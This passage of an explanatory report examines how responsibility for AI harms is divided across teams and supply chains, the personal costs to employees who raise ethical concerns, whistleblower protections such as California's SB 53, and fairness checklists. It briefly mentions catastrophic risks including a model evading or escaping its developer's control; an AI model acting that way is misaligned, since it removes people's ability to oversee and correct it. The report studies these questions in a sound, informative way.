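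This division between "what" and "how" leaves no one clearly responsible for some important choices. The client for the job-screening model asks for good applicants, and a data scientist uses managers' ratings as the labels. The client regards the labels as a technical detail and the data scientist believes she is following the client's instructions, so neither asks whether the ratings are fair.

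### How modular work divides responsibility

Practitioners also pass responsibility to other companies and teams. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) connect this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that programmers can use without understanding how they work. Modularity has been common since the 1970s, and nobody could realistically build today's large systems without something like it.

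Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The participants included employees of eight companies, university researchers and contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use. They usually acknowledged that AI could cause harm but thought that dealing with that harm was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

Widder (2023) explains in a later summary, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, how modular work leads to this belief. To judge whether a system is biased or open to misuse, people need to know where its data came from and how others will use it. Modular work scatters that knowledge among many people, and someone who can't get it will find it harder to feel responsible for where the data came from or how the system is used.

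What participants said varied with their place in the chain:

- An academic who had developed a general way to optimise models saw no particular danger in it, only the usual ways to abuse machine learning. Someone else at this early stage compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer turns into gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun".
- An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing parts expected the next engineer to know about bias. He placed final responsibility with the client who would deploy the service.
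- A technical lead at a company that sold virtual-reality services to defence clients was much closer to the users. He was glad that programme managers dealt with them, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Distance from users can't be the whole explanation. The technical lead knew who his customers were, and his company checked them before selling to them, but he still thought engineers should stay out of those conversations.

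Dividing the work can also create harm that no single company would find by testing its own part. Suppose a supplier sells the job-screening model to an employer. The model gives men an average score of 50 and equally qualified women an average of 48. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The supplier tests the model with a cut-off of 50, but the employer has far more applicants than jobs, so it sets the cut-off at 63.

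| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, in the supplier's test | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 63, in the employer's use | 9.7% | 6.7% | 0.69 |

The supplier can truthfully report that its model meets the four-fifths rule of thumb, yet the employer's results fall well below it. A small difference in average scores has a larger proportional effect among the highest scorers. Because the supplier doesn't know which cut-off the employer will use, and the employer doesn't know about the two-point gap, each could sincerely blame the other.

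According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users may be unaware of risks they are supposed to manage because of this kind of interaction, because suppliers keep what they know confidential, or because suppliers do not realise they have created a risk. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. In the example, the supplier would have to disclose the gap in average scores, and the employer would have to test its own cut-off.

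Poor records make the problem worse. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which failures are hard to trace and each company can plausibly blame another. The same can happen inside one company. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when several roles, teams or levels of management share responsibility, it can become so diluted that nobody has to answer for the outcome.

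Widder and Nafus did not compare modular projects with other kinds, so they can't separate the effect of modularity from the effects of profit or rapid growth. Some participants gave growth as the reason. One said his company was so focused on gaining users that ethical AI was "not really a big concern at this point". But modularity does help explain which ethical issues get attention. Privacy and narrow kinds of bias are well known and easy to turn into separate tasks. One researcher who worked on military AI wanted more discussion of measurable bias in weapons, but was less concerned about how his customers chose whom to target.

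### How "it is up to me" and "it is not my job" go together

Both attitudes make sense in a company without a shared procedure, even though they seem contradictory. Suppose two engineers notice that the job-screening model gives low scores to people with career breaks. They have no instructions about whom to tell, how much evidence to collect or who can delay the launch. One investigates in her own time because she thinks it is the right thing to do. The other says nobody has asked him to look into it. Neither has broken a rule, and the company cannot tell whether an engineer who reports nothing found no problem or never checked.

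A participant in Widder and Nafus's study gave much the same reason as the second engineer. He had no time set aside in a normal week to think about responsible AI, and nobody senior had told him to worry about it.

Another participant acted on her own judgement when a client asked her team to track the movements of garment workers, a project the client called "object tracking". She watched the training videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record a worker who took a break as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project a low priority until the client lost interest. This may have protected those workers, but because nobody objected formally, the company had no record to guide it when a similar client came along. The outcome also depended on someone watching the videos, and Widder and Nafus think she may have been the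 only person who did.

Some participants worked for companies that had an ethics procedure, so the lack of one is only part of the explanation. At one company, engineers usually completed the ethics assessment. A user-experience researcher there thought that someone who talked to customers might have useful answers, but he said "it was not my role". A participant developing body-scanning technology was unsure whether he had the authority to answer questions about the wider business. Some teams gave ethics documents to contractors, partly because the work could take surprisingly long.

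These companies had forms, but the forms often went to people without the necessary knowledge or authority. Decisions by senior managers could have a similar effect. One participant agreed with his company's decision to cancel two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns, but he learned about it from an announcement. He didn't expect managers to involve everyone, only to "make it possible to be involved".

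Good procedures can also lead developers to think less about ethics. A development lead at a healthcare company told Vakkuri and colleagues that strict regulations made many ethical requirements routine, so his team thought about ethics even less. The routine is mostly an advantage, since patients shouldn't have to depend on a developer's mood. But the team may be slower to notice a danger that the regulations don't cover.

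### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

A professional code might offer a shared standard without much bureaucracy. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes a well-known one. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on the ethical decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

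Participants responded to 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. The researchers told some participants to consider the ACM code and found no effect on their responses compared with those of a control group.

This is better evidence about codes than asking developers whether they find them useful, but it doesn't prove that the code has no effect. If the 168 participants had been split evenly, and about half of each group had chosen the more ethical option in a vignette, chance could easily have produced a gap of up to 15 percentage points between the groups. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest effect on any one vignette, although results across all 11 would be more precise. Participants may also have already shared the code's values and learned nothing new from reading it.

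The vignettes measured what people said they would do. Vakkuri and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they cite the experiment as showing that the code had no impact on practitioners' work practices. The effect at work could be smaller because of deadlines, or larger if an employee could use the code to support an objection.

The ACM also has little power to enforce its code. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) contrasts software development with medicine. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the licence to practise, but software developers generally need no licence. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that AI needs regulation rather than more guidelines. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't test this, since nobody in it faced a penalty for ignoring the code.

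The data suggested that news stories about unethical practices might work better. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research, reports that participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. The sample for this result was very small, and people who follow such stories may have been more concerned about ethics to begin with. Still, a real case might influence a developer more than a general principle, because it shows what the harm looks like and that someone noticed.

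### The case for personal judgement

A procedure can't specify every decision in advance, and someone has to notice when it doesn't fit. Companies therefore still need personal ethics, even though the evidence so far might suggest relying on procedures instead.

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI for fighting human trafficking. The researchers chose this field partly because its members are committed to a social goal, so commercial pressure or a lack of concern would be less likely to explain what went wrong.

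One team was developing a tool to identify workers who might be victims of exploitation. Frontline staff wanted it to include photographs, which would have helped to distinguish between people with similar names. The developers weighed this benefit against the danger to workers and decided that photographs carried "too much risk of harm". Even with a checklist that reminded them to consider privacy, they would still have had to judge how much a mistaken identity mattered compared with a leaked photograph.

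Another organisation built a chatbot for people who might be suffering exploitation. Its designers assumed that an abuser could be watching the screen, so they required no accounts, added a quick-exit button and made each session reset after two hours of inactivity. Someone had to imagine the user's situation before anyone could write these requirements.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that a checklist alone may be too rigid for decisions like these, which develop as the work goes on. They also point out that assessors can easily miss what a team chose not to collect. A reviewer of the workers' tool would see no photographs and might never learn that the team had left them out for ethical reasons.

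Committed individuals have also started practices that others later adopted. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team, were first authors on the papers that proposed model cards and datasheets. One participant in Widder and Nafus's study said his team removed parts of its software that made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies the person. Other people could still build face recognition themselves, but it would take more work.

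People can also act on their individual convictions together. In 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on AI for military drones, and the project stopped. Orr and Davis call this an anomaly because companies rarely respond so readily.

However, successes like these are easier to find than failures, and no one knows how many good ideas disappeared because one person stopped pushing for them. Participants in the anti-trafficking study also described tools that nobody maintained after the staff left, and a model for assessing people's vulnerability that few adopted.

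Conviction also leads people to opposite conclusions. One investigator in that study was willing to use almost any personal data to find exploitation, "regardless of any repercussions", and thought that protecting data above all else hindered the cause. Another participant, who built tools for police, accepted that investigators should sometimes have less power to identify individuals, and called this "completely justified for human rights". Both cared about victims, but whether a system protects someone's privacy shouldn't depend on which of them builds it, especially as the person affected may never learn that anyone made a choice.

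Committed people can also pass responsibility on to others. A technology developer in the same study said ethical questions were the responsibility of whoever applied a technology, not its creator. The investigator left the final decision about the evidence to the courts. By the time the courts decide, a system's builders have already chosen which patterns in the data count as suspicious.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people were better able to act on a concern when they had spare time and resources, experience of more than one kind of work, and an official role that supported them. One researcher could refuse to share victims' information with the police because the researcher's unit was responsible for protecting victims. Another participant believed that responsible development required working closely with the people who would use a tool or be affected by it, but lacked the money and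 contacts to do this and eventually lost motivation. Some of what looks like personal courage may therefore result from the organisation's support.

These conclusions rest on 14 interviews across very different organisations. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not observe anyone at work or interview trafficking survivors, so they can't say whether the participants' judgements were good for the people concerned. The study does give reason to doubt that ethical commitment is enough, since these participants were strongly committed.

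### Making personal judgement easier to share

Personal judgement is more useful to an organisation when other people can examine it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that developers record the assumptions they considered, the concerns people raised, the trade-offs they made and the options they rejected. On the job-screening project, a data scientist could write down why she used managers' ratings and who had doubted them. Her successor could then reconsider the choice without having to rediscover the problem.

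Widder and Nafus suggest ways to do this between companies. Each company could add what it learns to a model card as the model passes along the chain. Customers could also ask suppliers whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it were paid fairly. In the example of the two cut-offs, a supplier that recorded the average scores for men and women would give the employer a reason to test its own cut-off.

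A more radical option is to stop building general-purpose modules and work directly with the people a system will affect. Widder and Nafus describe a project in North Carolina where researchers created a software-based patient intake form with community health workers, meeting them every week for 19 months and then every two weeks for another six months. Few companies would spend that long on a form, but the health workers could object while the researchers were still deciding what to build, and the researchers knew who they had to answer to.

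## What raising concerns costs the people who do it

Employees who raise ethical concerns can damage their careers and sometimes their health. Ali and colleagues describe an "individualization of risk" in technology companies, where the company says it wants ethical products but the employee who points out an unethical one faces the consequences alone.

### How the risk falls on one person

When a company hires an ethics worker without giving her the authority to stop a launch or require a change, she has to persuade people instead, which takes a lot of diplomacy. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure the right people were in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, needed engineers' help but couldn't message them too often without harming the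 relationship.

The ethics worker has to argue for a delay herself, so her colleagues associate the delay with her. On the job-screening project, they would see the missed launch date but never meet the applicants the original model would have wrongly rejected.

| | The fault would cause serious harm | The fault would cause little harm |
|---|---|---|
| She objects and the team delays | The harm never happens, so colleagues see only the delay | Colleagues blame her for a needless delay |
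| She objects and the team launches anyway | She was right, which may embarrass the people who overruled her | She looks alarmist |
| She says nothing | She knew about the fault and kept quiet | Nobody notices |

Someone who notices a fault can avoid ending up worse off only by staying silent, and only if the fault turns out to be minor. Dave started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to be the one who saw a problem around a launch and had to become the whistleblower, and he realised there were "really no protections in place for me". He said the people under this pressure are often too junior to be making such decisions. Sam, who later moved to a non-profit, said that loudly calling for "more brakes" was risky because the company's process did not provide for it.

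The risk also accumulates for people whose job is to object. If each objection carried an independent 5 per cent chance of seriously damaging a career, an engineer who objected once would run that risk, but an ethics worker who objected to ten launches would run a risk of about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Even people whose job is to find faults struggle to get them fixed. In the 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini mentioned earlier, 80 per cent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that were not carried out. Ali and colleagues cite this as evidence that audited organisations often lack commitment to the process. An employee whose concerns are ignored has to keep working with the same team, while an outside auditor can at least move on to another client.

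Participants' behaviour in the interviews supports what they said about risk. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded because the subject was sensitive and they saw a risk to their position, and others were nervous about being quoted directly. This is good evidence that participants were afraid, but weaker evidence of how often companies retaliate, which the study did not measure.

### The burden on people from marginalised groups

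Many participants said people from marginalised groups were more likely to face this pressure. Ayesha, a Black woman, had noticed that the colleagues most invested in the work tended to come from these groups, and said having experienced discrimination made it "hit differently". She often felt she had to speak up about problems anywhere in the company. Some of the replies reminded her of white supremacist posts on internet forums, but in her position she had to answer them gracefully.

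If this pattern is general, the people who feel most obliged to object suffer the most for doing so. Participants often cited Timnit Gebru, the Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines, as an example of the danger of raising concerns. Ali and colleagues point out the irony that a field meant to protect marginalised people may exhaust them or drive them out of their jobs.

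A company's preference for numbers may add to the burden. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that model cards and similar practices can give measurement so much authority that knowledge from lived experience is disregarded. For example, an employee might recognise from her own job searches that the screening model penalises a certain kind of CV. She can't give her manager statistics to show this if the company has no record of applicants' ethnicity.

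The study was too small to compare what happened to different groups after they raised similar concerns, so it can't show how much heavier the burden is for some groups than for others. About half the participants were white and 60 per cent were men.

### Which concerns engineers raise

Most of those interviewees were ethics workers at large companies. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied software engineers more broadly, including contractors and people at small firms. They asked whether participants had ever had ethical concerns about a system, without defining "ethical". They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents.

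Military uses were the most common concern, raised by 17 respondents, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only three mentioned systems that make inequality worse, the category closest to what fairness toolkits measure. Many respondents were troubled by a system's purpose, which no adjustment to the model would have changed.

Widder and colleagues also sorted the concerns by how much of the business they called into question:

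| What the concern is about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that could wrongly deny people insurance | The client rejected the engineer's fix, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit |
| A whole product | Telecoms software that an engineer suspected was for government surveillance | He saw no way to change a product already in use, and did as little work as he could |
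| The organisation's purpose | Payday lending | The engineer thought raising it would mean asking the founders to close the business |

The bug was easy to raise because the company also wanted its cranes to be safe. With the insurance feature, the engineer had a workable solution, adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary, but he lacked the authority to make anyone adopt it. Another engineer objected when his boss wanted to track employees through an app on their own phones. He suggested switching off the tracking when they left the work site. His manager agreed about the privacy problem but rejected the fix as too much work.

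Some engineers got their way by giving a reason other than their ethical concern. One machine-learning researcher worried about software that identifies people from their faces. He told his managers that the team was too understaffed for that project and persuaded them to build a system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Others resisted more directly. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered the update. Another engineer, assigned to get past spam filters, deliberately did the job badly.

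Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need more power to resolve problems, not just more help in spotting them. The evidence supports this for the people they studied, but the survey attracted engineers who had already spotted a problem, so it can't show that spotting problems is easy for everyone else. The study also covered software in general, although most of the interviewees were building "smart" systems. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time.

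### Who can afford to object

Many participants said that money limited what they could do, even though software engineers are well paid and usually in demand, and so should find it easier than most employees to refuse work. Having children, debts or a medical condition made it harder to act, and savings made it easier. One interviewee no longer needed his salary because he had received life insurance money after his father's death.

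Immigration status also affects how risky it is to raise concerns. An interviewee explained that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas must leave the country if they lose their job and can't quickly find another. An engineer on such a visa may therefore keep quiet about a concern that a citizen would raise, and a manager could wrongly take that silence to mean the engineer has no objection.

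Raising a concern can harm a person's career beyond their current job. After one interviewee raised a concern about a project in the aid sector, a director said that the interviewee couldn't be fired under the contract, but that their career in that small sector was more or less over. Some respondents also found it harder to object to a friendly boss, and one interviewee said that working remotely made objecting easier because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

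Participants described anxiety, depression and isolation. One spent several weeks mostly in bed and couldn't face work emails after raising a concern that had no effect. Another was so distressed by what his employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. This man, who had quit more than one job over ethics, was also the engineer in the crane and insurance examples, so several of the study's most vivid accounts come from one person.

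These experiences show that raising concerns can severely harm the people who do it, but a voluntary survey can't show how often this happens. The distress respondents described is not quite burnout, which usually means exhaustion from prolonged stress at work. Ethics work could plausibly lead to burnout, though, because the same few people have to keep persuading new teams. Deng and colleagues found understaffed teams and insecure jobs in their review, conditions that leave these people with few colleagues to share the strain. Engineers who had found others with similar concerns, for example by starting a reading group, said they felt less alone.

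Unease about their work seems fairly common among developers. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo, more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Regret is much more common than open protest, though it may come too late for an objection to make a difference.

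### Departures from AI companies

Conflicts at the largest AI companies have become more public since 2024. Many of the employees who have spoken out were worried about catastrophic risk, for example that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Most of the studies described so far deal instead with product ethics, such as whether a hiring model treats women fairly. Employees with either concern may see a danger and be unable to stop a launch. But a company could take one kind of risk seriously and neglect the other, so evidence about how it handles one doesn't show how it handles the other.

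Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in the opinion piece *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns.

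In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, retaliation is very hard to prove in such cases, and the uncertainty may discourage other employees from speaking up.

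Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left at the end of July 2026, less than a year after joining from Meta. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) described her departure as one of several high-profile exits within weeks. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, and *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had not named a replacement. She worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times' reporting. In the same article, an OpenAI spokesperson said that no single person or team is in charge of AI ethics at the company, and that several research teams share the work as part of building models.

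This arrangement could be an improvement if those teams consider ethics earlier than a lone ethicist could. But it could also blur who has to respond to a concern, the problem Orr and Davis found in Australia. It would help to know whether any of the teams has time set aside for the work and the authority to delay a release. Bakalar's departure shows that the post was fragile, but these reports do not give her reasons for leaving, so we cannot conclude that she left in protest.

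David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, publicly criticized the company when he left, including in an essay in The Atlantic. Digital Market Reports reported in October 2026 that he had called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Departures like these are weak evidence about ordinary practice. Only a handful have drawn wide attention, at companies with thousands of employees, and journalists are much more likely to report a resignation in protest than a concern that a manager quietly resolved. The people who leave may also be unusually worried, or better able to quit than a colleague with a visa and a mortgage. The number of resignations could therefore overstate or understate how many employees have serious concerns. An informed insider's specific criticisms can still be valuable,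 especially if other staff or documents support them.

### Whether to stay or leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Frontier companies are those that build the most capable models. One argument for leaving is that skilled employees, whatever their motives, help a company move faster and make it look more responsible than it is. Employees may also find it easier to criticise the company once they no longer depend on it for a salary.

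The case for staying depends largely on who would take the employee's place. If the company hired someone less concerned about safety, it would lose an internal critic and barely slow down. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a dangerous release, and 15 of them resign without being replaced, the share who would object falls from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. Employees who stay can also see problems that the company never makes public.

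One engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues suggested staying at the company and changing it from a leadership position, but admitted that this would mean compromising one's ideals "quite heavily" on the way up. Someone who expects more influence after the next promotion can keep postponing an objection for years.

The results varied when engineers resigned or refused work. One turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wished he had taken the work and done it badly. Another heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. A third thought his departure had probably doomed a project because nobody else on it could program well enough. A large AI company can usually find another capable researcher, as the company in the first case did with its contractor. Palantir, a data-analysis company, kept its contract with the US immigration authorities even though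 its chief executive said he had lost some of his favourite employees over it.

Leaving therefore seems most likely to work when the employee is hard to replace or when many people leave together. One interviewee pointed out that the same is true of threatening to leave, because a company might not be able to cope with losing a large share of its staff. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 documented collective actions by technology workers. Acting together also makes it harder for a company to single out one person for blame. But hardly any of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed mentioned unions, and one who had tried to organise colleagues was doing it alone.

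### Legal protection for whistleblowers

In the United States, an AI employee's legal protection depends on where she works, what her job is and what kind of danger she reports. No single federal law covers all whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. Federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York's law as an exception.

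SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, applies to AI developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of such a company can report a breach of the law, including a failure to disclose a serious safety incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns.

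The protection is narrower when the danger does not involve a breach of the law. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law counts only certain causes, such as a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon or evades its developer's control.

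Protection also depends on who receives the report. The text of the law, as published by CounselStack, protects these employees when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports. Journalists are not on the list, so an employee who gave the same information to a newspaper would need another source of protection.

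SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for safety. Contractors were removed from the bill as it was amended, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large" under the law. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, because an employee can seek damages and a court order, and the company may have to prove that it did not retaliate. LawAI says that the European Union's whistleblower rules, unlike SB 53, also protect a whistleblower's family members. This could matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

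Congress has considered broader protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of early December 2026, neither proposal appears to have become law.

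These measures would do little for most of the engineers in the studies of product ethics. The job-screening company has not trained a frontier model, so SB 53 does not apply to it. If its engineer works in California and reasonably believes that the model illegally discriminates against women, the state's general whistleblower law protects her when she tells a government agency or her manager. It does not cover complaints about a model that is unfair but lawful. The federal proposals would probably not help either, because an unfair hiring model rarely endangers public health, public safety or national security.

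## Whether formal roles, reviews and laws change practice

If deadlines, rewards and missing procedures keep responsible AI work out of products, companies that change these conditions should do more of that work, and their models should harm fewer people. Many companies have made such changes in recent years. There is fairly good evidence that these changes lead companies to do more responsible AI work, but hardly any research has tested whether their models harm fewer people.

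### Roles and routines since 2023

In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, responsible AI work usually depended on individuals who took it up themselves. Developers came across biases by accident, or started a fairness check after an informal chat with a colleague. Some employers told staff to respond to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, instead of looking for bias.

Studies published since 2023 describe more organised practices. Companies employ responsible AI engineers, user researchers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Many practitioners report set procedures for fairness testing, and some teams keep databases of user-reported failures. Some companies have replaced voluntary guidelines with compulsory checklists and internal audits, and some check AI tools against risk limits before releasing them.

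Some companies now set performance targets for documenting models. Before 2023, people who did this work mostly did so on their own initiative, and employers rarely rewarded them for it. Deng and colleagues report that the targets keep people at this laborious task, as one would expect if a lack of rewards was part of the problem. But their review cites only two studies for this, and a target for writing documents doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them.

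Organisations can also impose a formal requirement without providing the means to meet it. A few of the reviewed studies looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Organisations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal their commitment, but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it, so the testing remained improvised. The job-screening company could easily do the same by adding "test for bias" to its launch form without giving anyone time to do the testing.

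It is hard to tell how much the new roles caused the new routines. A company that creates a responsible AI role probably already cared more about the subject, or faced more outside pressure, than one that doesn't. Researchers who interview people in these roles will also hear mostly about companies that have them. Practitioners still complained in 2025 that their employers gave the work low priority, so the new roles have not removed the original problem.

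### What practitioners said would help

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations about what helped or hindered responsible AI work. Participants said their employers mostly acted when journalists or regulators pushed them to, and seldom held anyone accountable for the results. They wanted to work for companies that anticipated harm before building a system, made responsible AI part of all their business processes, and settled ethical disagreements according to their published values.

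Companies have since provided some of this, mainly the roles and procedures. It is much less clear that they now settle disagreements between ethics and revenue differently. Practitioners know where their own projects got stuck, but most had never worked in the kind of organisation they were describing, so their wishes are only a guide to what might work.

*Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021), a small British-led study based on 54 survey responses and six interviews, found similar gaps in support. Fewer than two thirds of respondents were confident that they knew whom to approach with an ethical concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think about the consequences of their work. Only 13 per cent thought that a company's executives should share responsibility for ethical design. Respondents also wanted practical help more than further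 statements of principle. Thirteen per cent had used ethical design specifications and 28 per cent said they would find them useful, while about 20 per cent had used codes of conduct and about 24 per cent said they would find those useful.

### A fairness checklist in 2020 and 2024

A checklist is one of the simplest procedures a company can adopt. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, designed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. After 14 interviews, they held 27 workshops in which participants marked the items that would be easy or difficult for their teams. The finished checklist covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to changes after launch. It asks teams to examine their data for possible harm and to define their own fairness criteria. Some participants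 had worried that teams would game a target score, and the checklist does not set one.

Participants hoped the checklist would protect people who object. One said the process had no set point for raising concerns, so the only way to raise them was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Several compared a checklist to the "big red button" in software security. They wanted anyone to be able to stop a release without becoming known as a troublemaker.

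Accessibility, which means making products usable by people with disabilities, had already followed this path at one participant's company. A list of checks made clear what a product needed, even if only one person asked for a review. Teams kept releasing products with accessibility problems at first, but later began to hold them back. Another participant remembered that the company took years to start writing software that worked in other languages from the outset. Either procedure might have seemed useless if judged after six months.

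Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the same checklist to their own projects. Only three had used it before, and one more had used a different ethics checklist. The others adapted it during an interview of about an hour because the researchers asked them to. The study is therefore weaker evidence of adoption than Deng and colleagues suggest when they cite it as a notable change from when such checklists were rarely part of daily work.

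The study is more informative about the work a checklist creates. Someone has to add the rules for a particular industry, decide which items to drop, and turn broad questions into tasks. One participant loved the question about who would gain or lose power because of a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Participants mostly thought this work belonged to product or project managers, who already handled other compliance tasks. This would put the same person in charge of both the ethical requirements and the schedule, as in the survey by Vakkuri and colleagues.

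One participant wanted to add fairness to the existing privacy review to avoid "review fatigue". That would give fairness an established place in the process, but Madaio and colleagues warn that it could be overlooked among the privacy questions. A privacy reviewer might check that the job-screening company had permission to store old applications but never ask whether managers had rated those applications fairly.

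The 2020 participants had wanted a way to stop a release, but the 2024 participants often didn't know who would have the authority to stop one. One wondered whether a senior manager or someone with expertise in fairness would decide whether to go ahead after a fairness assessment. Another said that the checklist had no clear owner, and that executives cared about fairness while the managers below them cared more about performance.

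Even so, working through a checklist seems to have helped some teams. One practitioner's team discussed an ethics checklist at the start of each project, and could refer back to that discussion when someone later asked why the model used data on race or sex. The discussion helped more than the completed form. Its value depended on people taking part in good faith, and the practitioner did not know how to make a company do that.

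Both studies relied on practitioners' accounts of their own work, and neither measured whether a model became fairer. The second study's sample was small and came largely from the researchers' networks. Madaio and colleagues had a stake in the results because they had designed the checklist, although they reported its weaknesses at length.

### What privacy law suggests

Privacy is the best available example of an ethical concern that became a legal duty. Deng and colleagues suggest that laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation help to explain why privacy came first in the surveys mentioned earlier. Morley and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked which principles respondents' companies claimed to follow. Privacy and security were the most common answers, at 41 per cent, while autonomy and solidarity came last, at 7 per cent. Practitioners found it hard to justify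 the cost of ethical design without a clear return, but the law requires companies to pay for data protection.

However, privacy did not come first in every survey. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, appear to describe one of the surveys that the review counts. They received 99 usable responses from AI practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries. Transparency came first with 77.8 per cent, followed by accountability with 71.7 per cent and privacy with 69.7 per cent, a difference of two people between second and third place. The figures combine both groups, so practitioners alone may have answered differently, but the survey is a reason not to treat privacy's first place as settled.

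The law is also unlikely to fully explain why practitioners value privacy. In one study in the review, members of the American public, who had no compliance duties, gave privacy more weight than AI practitioners did. Practitioners may value privacy partly for the same reasons as everyone else. A better test would compare practitioners' priorities before and after a privacy law took effect, or in similar countries with and without one.

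A law can also narrow people's idea of ethics. In a survey by Morley and colleagues, 91 per cent of respondents called ethical design very important, but many of them seemed to think it meant little more than complying with data protection rules. An engineer with that view could protect every applicant's data and still build a model that rejected qualified women.

In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 81.8 per cent of respondents blamed a lack of ethical knowledge for the difficulty of putting ethics into practice, making it the most common answer. The next most common were the absence of legal frameworks (69.7 per cent) and of monitoring bodies (68.7 per cent), so most respondents saw a place for law.

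### The EU AI Act in December 2026

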